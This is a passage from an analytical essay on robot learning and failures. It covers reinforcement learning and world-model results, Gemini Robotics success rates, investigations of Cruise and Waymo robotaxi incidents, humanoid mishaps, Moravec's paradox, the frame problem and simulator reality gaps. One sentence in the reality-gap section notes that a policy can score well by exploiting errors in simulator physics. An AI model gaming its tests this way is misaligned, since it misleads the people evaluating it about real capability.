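Reinforcement learning goes further than correction, because the results of the robot's own attempts change its policy. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley came fairly close to a matched comparison of reinforcement learning and imitation in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their robots practised tasks such as inserting a memory stick into a motherboard, while a person stepped in to correct bad attempts. After one to two and a half hours of practice, the robots succeeded nearly every time. Policies trained by imitation with a comparable amount of human help succeeded about half as often.

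This is good evidence that practice can teach precise movement more efficiently than copying. Small errors in force or angle matter a lot when inserting a memory stick, and a demonstrator has no reason to record hundreds of near misses.

Physical Intelligence applied reinforcement learning to a large vision-language-action model (VLA) in *π∗0.6* (November 2025). The robot first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task, while a person marks each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes takes over. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain before the task is finished. If an action brings the robot closer to finishing than the network predicted, it is labeled "good", and otherwise "bad". The VLA trains on all the recordings, with the labels as part of its input. During deployment, it always receives the "good" label, so it produces the kind of action that sped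 up the task in training.

On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In a narrower test, the team counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar ended up in the right position. Practice raised the success rate to 97% without any corrections from an operator.

The comparison with the earlier policy isn't matched, because the later one also had more recordings of the same jobs, some with human corrections. The collar test is better controlled, since the additional recordings came only from the robot's own attempts, but the team didn't test whether an equal number of careful human demonstrations would have fixed the collar problem too.

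These tests measure speed and reliability at a practised job, so they don't show whether practice would remove a shortcut like GR00T's downward reach for "red". Reinforcement learning would strengthen the shortcut if the red object were always at the bottom during practice, because reaching down would always earn the reward. It would discourage the shortcut if the red object were sometimes on top, but so would imitation learning from demonstrations with the object in both places. For this kind of failure, varied scenes may matter more than whether the robot learns by acting.

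The results of practice also depend on the quality of the feedback. Pan and colleagues used a corrector's verdicts as an extra reward while training π0.5 in the LIBERO simulator, with the same amount of practice in every condition. With a reward only at the end of each task, π0.5 averaged 74.8% success. Adding verdicts from the untrained corrector lowered the average to 71.0%, while verdicts from the trained one raised it to 76.0%. Nearly all the benefit was on long tasks, where success rose from 56% to 63%, presumably because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of many steps went wrong.

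### Learning what actions do from video

A world model predicts what will happen next, and a robot's world model needs to predict what will happen after a particular action. With a good enough world model, a robot could predict the results of actions without performing them and would need less physical practice.

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta tested how much of this a model can learn by watching. They hid parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video and trained the model to predict what was missing. It predicts a compressed description of the hidden part, so it doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree.

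Internet video doesn't include motor commands, so the researchers froze the video model and trained another network on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm. This network learned to predict how the robot's movements would change the scene. The researchers used no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

The robot starts with a picture of the goal. The model predicts the results of many possible movements, and the robot carries out the one whose predicted result looks most like the goal. The robot then takes a new picture and plans again, so it gets feedback at every step, although it never practised in training.

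The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. It picked up a cup and moved it to a new place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained by imitation on far more robot recordings, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The team made only about ten attempts per task in each laboratory, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The robot needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and its performance depended on where the camera stood. For jobs with several stages, people also had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals.

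A successor, *V-JEPA 2.1* (2026), improves how the model learns from video and reports a grasping success rate 20 points higher than its predecessor's.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a robot must act to learn the effects of its actions. But the recordings suit passive learning unusually well. When an operator commands an arm to move left, it moves left almost regardless of the operator's reason, so there is little confounding. How hard to grip a cup is harder to learn from recordings, as in the example of the wet and dry cups.

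### How well Google's robots do

Google's Gemini Robotics 2 (July 2026) combines several of these ideas. The action model learns mostly from recordings, and a planner called ER 2 monitors the work and can trigger another attempt. The table shows Google's reported success rates, taken from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Body | Task | Success rate (%) |
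|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3 |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4 |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7 |
| Humanoid, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92 |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44 |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40 |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36 |
| | Use a dustpan | 32 |
| Two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6 |
| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9 |
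| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2 |

A robot's body strongly affects which tasks are difficult. For a two-fingered gripper, sealing a plastic bag can be harder than precise insertion, because a rigid part stays at a predictable angle in the gripper, while a bag changes shape whenever a finger touches it. Google DeepMind's Kanishka Rao considers true dexterity a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

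The planner can monitor a job fairly well. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that earlier versions checked for success using still pictures, while ER 2 uses live video and can catch a spill or a slip halfway through a movement. They tested it with a real action model, a simulated one and a person steering the robot, and it beat the previous planner in all three set-ups. The test with a person is particularly informative because a skilled operator makes few clumsy movements, so most of the remaining failures should be the planner's.

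ER 2 is worse at judging how far along a task is. But its score of 57.4% on the five progress bands counts all wrong bands equally, so mistaking 39% complete for 41% lowers the score as much as mistaking a task not yet started for a finished one. If most errors are small, 57.4% is good enough for many jobs. If ER 2 sometimes mistakes a half-sealed bag for a sealed one, the robot will move on too early, which is the failure that Inner Monologue was meant to prevent.

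Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which followed in November 2026, claims "human-level dexterity" with five-fingered hands. Google reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than before on more than 200 laboratory tasks, with movements 20% to 30% faster. If these are relative gains, a task that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. Even 80% would be well below a person's success rate at sealing a bag. The gains can't apply to every result in the table, because a rate of 89.6% can't rise by 30%.

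In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, which had the 96% success rate, the robot corrected gaps in the trays by itself, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). This suggests that feedback contributed to that rate. However, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google hasn't said how long the pilot lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line moved. Google also hasn't reported what the rate would be with the planner's checks switched off. Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, UA.News reports, and Carolina Parada, who leads Google DeepMind's robotics work, says developers have to choose between top accuracy at a few jobs and competence at many.

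Part of the improvement in 2.5 came from practice in simulation. According to Infobae, Google's Gemini 4 Argon builds a detailed digital copy of a scene from camera recordings and generates thousands of simulated trials in it, which engineers combine with real demonstrations. Apptronik, which makes the humanoid, says the models improved markedly in a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when they moved to the factory. So even the industrial result doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of additional data.

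### What improved without new interaction

Some robots improve when researchers make better use of existing recordings. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs) that generate written reasoning before they move. A general-purpose model had written notes on each recorded demonstration, about details such as the objects in view, the plan and the available footholds. Many of these notes were distracting, so the researchers looked for the useful ones.

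Their method gives each set of notes Z a weight:

w(Z) = P(Z and A | C) / P(Z | C and A),

where C is the situation and A is what the demonstrator did. The top of the fraction is high if the VLA would have written those notes and then chosen the right action without seeing the answer. Dividing by the bottom corrects for notes that are easy to write once the answer is known. The method favours notes with high weights and trains a new VLA on them.

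Compared with VLAs that wrote every kind of note, the new ones had 28% higher success at handling objects and 101% higher navigation scores, and did 21% better on a measure of car collisions. Notes on affordances were especially useful for legged robots. The method therefore identified which facts matter to a particular body without new movement by that body. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since a VLA that has to list every object in a room before moving is a weak baseline.

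Several other failures have shrunk without physical practice. Recordings from more angles nearly solved the camera problem in LIBERO-Plus. Among general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.5 at finding its way through buildings with the same robot and sensors. *V-JEPA 2* suggests that basic reaching and placing can also improve without physical practice. A lack of physical interaction can't have been the main obstacle in these cases.

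Current feedback is much harder to replace, and planners that receive it recover more often. The remaining problem is mostly interpretation, since even the trained corrector misidentifies the cause more than 40% of the time. It also can't diagnose anything its cameras don't show.

The best evidence that practice during training helps comes from tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting a memory stick. Practice may also help the five-fingered hands, because tying a bag involves forces that recordings of images and joint positions mostly leave out. But the hands might equally need touch sensors, better fingers or ten times as many demonstrations, and no experiment has yet compared these options on the same hand.

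## Accidents and failures of machines in public use

An accident report starts from a single failure, unlike a laboratory trial, which measures successes over a known number of attempts. A good report shows that the failure can happen, and sometimes how it happened. It can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody investigates the drives on which nothing went wrong. Investigators also tend to pick dramatic cases, and much of their evidence comes from the company whose machine failed.

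The best-documented cases involve robotaxis, which are embodied agents that carry passengers without a driver. The robotaxi in the most thoroughly investigated crash wasn't run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It used separate software components to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. The crash is therefore evidence about how a machine uses feedback from its body, not about whether a model can learn physics from text.

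### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in central San Francisco against the signal and stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane. A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then ran her over and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

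Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The table counts seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Time (s) | Events on the road | Response of the robotaxi's software |
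|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman walks across the robotaxi's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time, and speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | She and the Nissan are on course to collide | Compares both paths with the robotaxi's own, but not with each other |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Soon begins to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet in front of the robotaxi | Doesn't brake yet |
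| −0.25 | She is lying in the lane | Detects that something occupies the space ahead, then brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops on top of her | Selects a pullover |
| 1.83 | The robotaxi starts to drag her | Carries out the pullover |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins against her body | Records a loss of traction |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel has turned less than the others | Registers a fault and begins to stop |
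| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest | |

The central mistake was classifying the collision as a side impact. The software determined where a collision occurred by looking up where it had last tracked the other object. That tracking relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the robotaxi's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

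Cruise programmed its cars to pull over after many collisions because a car stopped in traffic is itself a hazard. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the location of the impact, its apparent severity and the kind of road user involved. Such a manoeuvre aims for a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets also encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly.

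Under the existing rule, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have correctly stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped a door, but it is safe only if nobody is under the wheels.

To avoid dragging the pedestrian, the software needed her correct location. Recognising her as a person would have changed nothing, because the software already treated any unidentified small object as a possible person when it chose its response to a collision. A VLM that correctly described the scene as "a pedestrian has been hit by a car" would have had the same problem if it had placed her to the left of the car.

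The robotaxi then received several signals that were inconsistent with a side impact. Its left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them. The wheels also met resistance. This is close to planning without feedback, because the sensors measured the consequences of the manoeuvre but the software didn't use those measurements to correct its estimate of where she was.

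The dragging eventually ended only because the wheel sensors detected a mismatch between the wheels, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

An ordinary map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed still, and misclassifying the collision as a side impact would have caused no further harm.

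It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent calculated that it would have had to send a braking command by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent also wrote that the crash may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that deadline. Koopman argues that a pedestrian stuck in the next lane was already a warning. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

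Remote staff couldn't have prevented the dragging, because the car was already pulling over when they connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should wait for remote staff and establish where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

Cruise described this as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, although NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had received two reports of Cruise crashes involving pedestrians. Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that estimate is right and such collisions are independent, the chance of at least one in five million miles was 5% to 39%.

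California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company halted its driverless fleet two days later. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the remedy as an update that would have kept the car stationary. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

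Cruise's handling of the aftermath did at least as much damage as the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed state and federal regulators the next day, but the briefing teams didn't mention it. They relied on a video to show it, and a poor internet connection may have interrupted the playback.

Interested parties paid for both reports, which is an obvious weakness. Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That makes their admissions, such as the one about the visible legs, more credible.

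### Setting off too early

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has had related problems with cars that stop correctly and then start again too soon. US law requires drivers behind or facing a school bus to stay stopped while it loads children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, attributes the failure to an August 2025 software update. The software has a feature that keeps the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, and the software began to classify the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus. The car then moved off to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.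 The filing doesn't give the number of stopped school buses the cars met, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the citations.

Waymo corrected the software in November 2025, but the violations continued. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, doesn't explain why the worker answered incorrectly. The car had stopped in the right place and requested the right information, so the error that set it moving was human.

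In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 update had failed, since most of the known violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Counting violations won't settle this, as the Austin case shows, because a faulty prediction and a wrong answer from a remote worker can both result in a car driving past a bus.

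A crash in May 2026 is closer to the Cruise case. A Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled by hand, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove forward without a signal to go and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports Waymo's finding that the software didn't reliably keep applying an officer's instruction once the officer was out of view.

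In both crashes the software detected the crucial fact but failed to retain it when the view got worse. π0.5, which has no memory of earlier steps, failed in the same way with the empty drawer in the simulated kitchen. This kind of failure can be explained without a philosophical account of meaning. The software needs to keep a record of what it can no longer see and treat that record as more reliable than an apparently empty road.

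### Water and traffic cones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but didn't stop it. The flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, as WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026) describes.

This was a failure to act on an affordance. The software had information about whether the road could carry the car, but used it only to adjust the car's speed, and driving slowly into a deep current is not much safer than driving fast. People also struggle to judge the depth of brown water from its surface, and human drivers regularly make the same mistake.

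Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the company's first response, an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles that uses weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that are likely to flood. This is probably right while engineers work on a proper fix, but it doesn't improve the cars' judgement of water and relies on people predicting where the floods will be.

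Closed motorway lanes have been harder to deal with. On one day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a failure of perception, as in the second case the software may have represented the cones correctly and still steered between them.

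Waymo updated the software in June. Between 1 October and 9 November its cars entered closed lanes another 11 times, according to Tiền Phong, including three times after the company had tightened its operating limits. None of these entries caused a collision. California then barred Waymo from the state's motorways, and the company stopped using motorways across the country. The repeated failures suggest that lane closures vary widely in their physical layout, and that software corrected for the layouts seen so far does not handle all the others.

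### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) called broken traffic lights a routine problem for a self-driving car, so the stoppage looks like a basic failure of physical reasoning.

Waymo says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first, and the company says the power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and didn't appear to be a fault in the cars' software.

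The distinction is fair, but it understates the software's shortcomings a little. A car that needs a person to confirm that a traffic light is out can't handle that situation on its own, and this usually goes unnoticed because remote staff make up for it. A Stanford CIS commentary also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Stopping to ask for help is cautious when one car does it, but much less so when hundreds of cars depend on the same staff. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo has since begun updating its cars to account for regional power cuts.

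Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In the Cruise crash, the car should have stayed still, while during the power cut Waymo's cars should mostly have kept moving or parked out of the way. No default action is safe in both situations, so the car has to work out which one it is in.

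### Crash rates against human drivers

None of these cases shows that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, and Waymo claims that its cars are safer. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the company's figures around the time of the school-bus recall showed 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer gives the pedestrian result as 12 times fewer injury crashes, which is the same figure expressed as a ratio.

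Waymo computed these rates itself and has a strong interest in the result. The comparison depends on which human drivers, roads and crashes it includes. Even so, an 80% reduction is large enough that a fair amount of bias in Waymo's favour would not erase it. If the true human rate on comparable roads were only half of Waymo's benchmark, its cars would still have 60% fewer injury crashes.

Crash rates and recalls measure different things. Driving past a school bus or into a construction zone doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something, so a fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly take risks that a learner driver would avoid. A robotaxi can also be much better than people at avoiding crashes with common causes, such as drunkenness or phone use, but much worse at handling rare situations, such as a person under the car.

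In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. By Waymo's account, reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are still examining the crash. If Waymo is right, the crash shows that robotaxis are good at using current feedback, even though the statistics count it as a collision with a child.

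### Humanoid robots in 2026

Several humanoid robots also made the news in 2026 for hitting people or falling over. These incidents are much weaker evidence than the robotaxi cases because the public explanations are brief and don't include sensor records like those Exponent had.

A G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, kicked a child while a person was reportedly controlling it remotely. If so, the kick is not evidence about the robot's reasoning. The operator may not have had a clear view of the child, or children may have been allowed to stand too close to the robot.

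Qualcomm blamed a communication fault when its robot fell over at the Computex trade show. If so, the link to the robot's body failed, which is a hardware failure rather than a grounding failure. Qualcomm sells communication chips, so it had little reason to invent that excuse. But a humanoid that can balance using its own sensors and computer shouldn't need an outside connection to stay upright, so the design may be partly at fault.

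In the remaining case, another G1 struck its handler while trying to get up. This is the only case that could plausibly involve reasoning cut off from the physical situation. The explanation in circulation comes from someone who says he works for a different robot company and presumably had no access to the robot's records. Software for standing up often uses only joint and balance sensors. If this robot's did, it swung its limbs in response to the floor and its own posture, with no information about the person beside it. A camera wouldn't have helped unless the software used it to limit the movement. But a faulty motor or a badly timed command from the handler could also have caused the blow, and the cause can't be determined without the robot's records.

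## Why these failures are hard to anticipate

Investigators could explain the Cruise crash fairly well once they had the car's records. But presumably nobody at Cruise foresaw it, or they would have made the car stay where it was. Laboratory failures can be surprising too. Hardly anyone who watched a robot arm pack two fruits would guess that it would grasp at air when one was missing. Such failures are hard to predict for at least five reasons, and more testing helps with only some of them.

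### Easy for people, hard for robots

A robot that can do a hard task may still fail at an easy one. For example, its planner may organise a dinner for forty well while its arm drops the plates. Such failures are hard to anticipate because people often judge others by the hardest thing they have seen them do. This works for people because nearly every adult who can plan a dinner can also carry a plate.

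In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) recounts that by 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", an observation researchers now call Moravec's paradox.

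Like Brooks, he pointed to evolution, which has had far longer to work on seeing and moving than on abstract reasoning. He added that people don't notice how good they are at the older skills, because everyone else is good at them too.

Moravec thought the gap would close. He estimated that imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion calculations per second, and expected computers to reach that speed in less than fifty years. A single high-end graphics chip now exceeds it, but robots still have trouble using dustpans. Either his estimate was too low or robots needed more than computing power.

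People disagree about whether Moravec's paradox is a law. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) treats it as a real regularity and uses it to guess which jobs will be hard to automate. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, and ignore those that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, so they fit the paradox whether or not it holds in general. Narayanan adds that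 people used to cite computer vision as an example, but stopped when it improved dramatically around 2012.

This is a good argument against using the paradox to forecast progress, but it doesn't make robot failures easier to foresee. If a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, people can't predict robot failures from their own sense of what is easy. Few people would have guessed that the five-fingered hands that reliably unscrewed a light bulb would often fail with a dustpan.

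Robot engineers know that a robot that plans well may still handle objects poorly. They also know that some tasks that seem easy will turn out to be hard, but they can't identify those tasks from that knowledge alone.

### Taking a cup from a cupboard

*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a robot that has to take a teacup from a cupboard. A classical AI program plans this with sentences about what each action changes, such as "moving the cup changes its position". These sentences don't logically imply that the cup is still white afterwards, or that the teapot is still on the counter. A programmer could add a sentence for everything that each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties would require nearly M × N sentences, or almost 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

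John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. Logicians have since found ways to express a default rule that things stay the same unless there is evidence of change, and the encyclopedia considers the technical problem more or less solved.

But the default gives the wrong answer if there was a spoon in the cup, because the spoon has moved too, although nobody moved it directly. The robot can't recheck every stored fact after every movement, so it has to work out which facts are relevant to its job. The cup's being within reach of the teapot now matters if the robot is making tea, and the bare shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Philosophers still disagree about how a system could determine relevance in general.

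The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrated the difficulty with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot is built to work out all the consequences of its actions. Its bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing the ones to ignore when its bomb explodes.

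Dennett also explained why people overlook these facts. Making a midnight snack requires knowing that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also hold the knife. People use such facts without noticing, so a tester is unlikely to write them down.

The cup also illustrates the qualification problem, which is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to work. The cupboard door has to open, the cup can't be stuck to the shelf or have anything resting on it, and its handle has to be sound. McCarthy's example in *Circumscription* is crossing a river in a rowboat, which needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. As with Dreyfus's rules for holding a glass, someone can always think of another condition.

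McCarthy's solution was a rule for jumping to conclusions. Let P(x) mean "x prevents the robot from taking the cup", and let A(P) be everything the robot knows about such obstacles. Then for any description Φ,

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

If a description Φ fits everything the robot knows about obstacles, and everything Φ describes is an obstacle, the robot concludes that there are no others. For example, if it knows only that a stack of plates is in the way, it concludes that the plates are the only obstacle. If it later learns that the cup is stuck to the shelf, it withdraws that conclusion.

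McCarthy acknowledged that in a puzzle everyone agrees there are no unmentioned obstacles, but in life a robot can only conjecture this. Its conjecture is correct only if it has taken all the relevant facts into account.

Language models have similar trouble even though they don't use formal logic. *ProRAC* (2025) links their errors about actions to the frame problem, the qualification problem and the problem of indirect effects, like the moving spoon. Models sometimes invent a condition and then treat a possible action as impossible because of it. The models in the simulated kitchen also missed an indirect effect when they tipped mugs to read the labels and spilled the balls inside.

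One could object that a trained policy contains no list of sentences, so the list's length can't be a problem for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical frame problem doesn't come up in the daily work of researchers whose robots respond directly to their surroundings. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025), a position paper, argues that a system can learn through trial and error what is relevant and what an action requires.

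Learning the conditions for an action by trial and error may well help a robot, but it does little to help people predict the robot's failures. An engineer can read a list of conditions and notice that it doesn't mention a spoon in the cup, whereas a trained policy's conditions are spread across billions of numbers. Trial and error also teaches only the conditions that vary during practice, so a robot that has practised only with empty cups has had no reason to learn about spoons.

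### Tests with the same blind spots

A designer who thinks of a cup as having a position, a size and a colour will probably build a simulator in which cups have only those three properties. Testers then vary these properties, and the robot passes. If wet cups slip from the robot's grip, the tests won't reveal it, because the simulator has no wet cups.

Simulators leave out a lot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list many of the omissions:

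- Most simulators treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, while real arms bend and vibrate under load.
- They simplify contact, although real materials deform under pressure and friction changes with speed.
- They rarely model batteries. A real battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the joints just when the robot needs a fast movement.
- They usually leave out wear, and represent people as simple agents that follow set patterns.

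*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds that simulators often give a policy the exact position of every object, which no real sensor does. A policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this reality gap from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the difference between a policy π's scores in simulation and in reality. *SimFoundry* (2026) measured both scores for several policies. The table shows two of its tasks, with the real success rate first and the simulated one second.

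| Real / simulated success (%) | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 100 / 34 | 100 / 64 | 40 / 0 |
| Store a marker | 48 / 4 | 60 / 20 | 32 / 0 |

The simulator greatly underestimated how well the policies performed, but it never ranked a worse policy above a better one. For the dishes, the correlation between real and simulated scores is 0.88, but with only three policies, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, nearly a third of the time.

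*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that it matters less for a simulation to match the real success rate than to rank policies correctly and reproduce which changes make them fail. That is reasonable for a developer choosing between two policies, but someone deciding whether a robot can carry hot soup needs the actual rate.

A policy can behave differently in simulation and in the real world even when its success rates are similar. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but "in different ways". Counting only successes would not reveal this difference, so the simulated attempts might not show how the real ones will eventually fail.

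Scoring rules can also be flawed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write robot programs, cites an analysis of failed attempts by a system called OpenRUA. About a quarter involved a condition for success that the instruction didn't mention, or a scoring rule that contradicted the instruction. Those errors were found because someone examined the failures. The opposite error, passing a robot that did the wrong thing, is harder to catch because people seldom examine successes.

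Aljalbout and colleagues offer the best objection, that a simulator doesn't have to be exact as long as the policy can cope with how it differs from the real world. Engineers often train policies in thousands of simulated worlds with randomly varied friction, weight and lighting, so that the real world is just one more variation. Policies trained in simulation have walked over rough ground and beaten human champions at drone racing.

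This works well when the simulator includes the right properties but gives them the wrong values. It is less reliable when a property is missing, though a policy that can handle random pushes might also handle some problems nobody anticipated. Simulators that learn from video may eventually do better, since they could learn the effects of wetness without anyone specifying it, provided the recordings show wet cups being dropped.

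### Parts that work separately

Engineers usually test one part of a robot by making assumptions about the rest. For example, the emergency stop on a factory arm bolted to the floor cuts the power, and the arm stops moving. A humanoid needs power to balance, so the same button would make it collapse, possibly onto the person the button was meant to protect. Testing the button and the balancing software separately can miss this danger because each can pass all its tests.

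CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (September 2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to move the humanoid into a neutral standing position before cutting the power. This also assumes that the robot has room to lower its arms, that the floor isn't slippery, and that the robot isn't holding anything. The Cruise crash was similar, because the rule for pulling over relied on the tracking software to locate the woman correctly.

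Engineers can't test every combination of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a wet floor or a full tray, combine in more than a million ways. Most are presumably harmless, but engineers don't know in advance which ones aren't.

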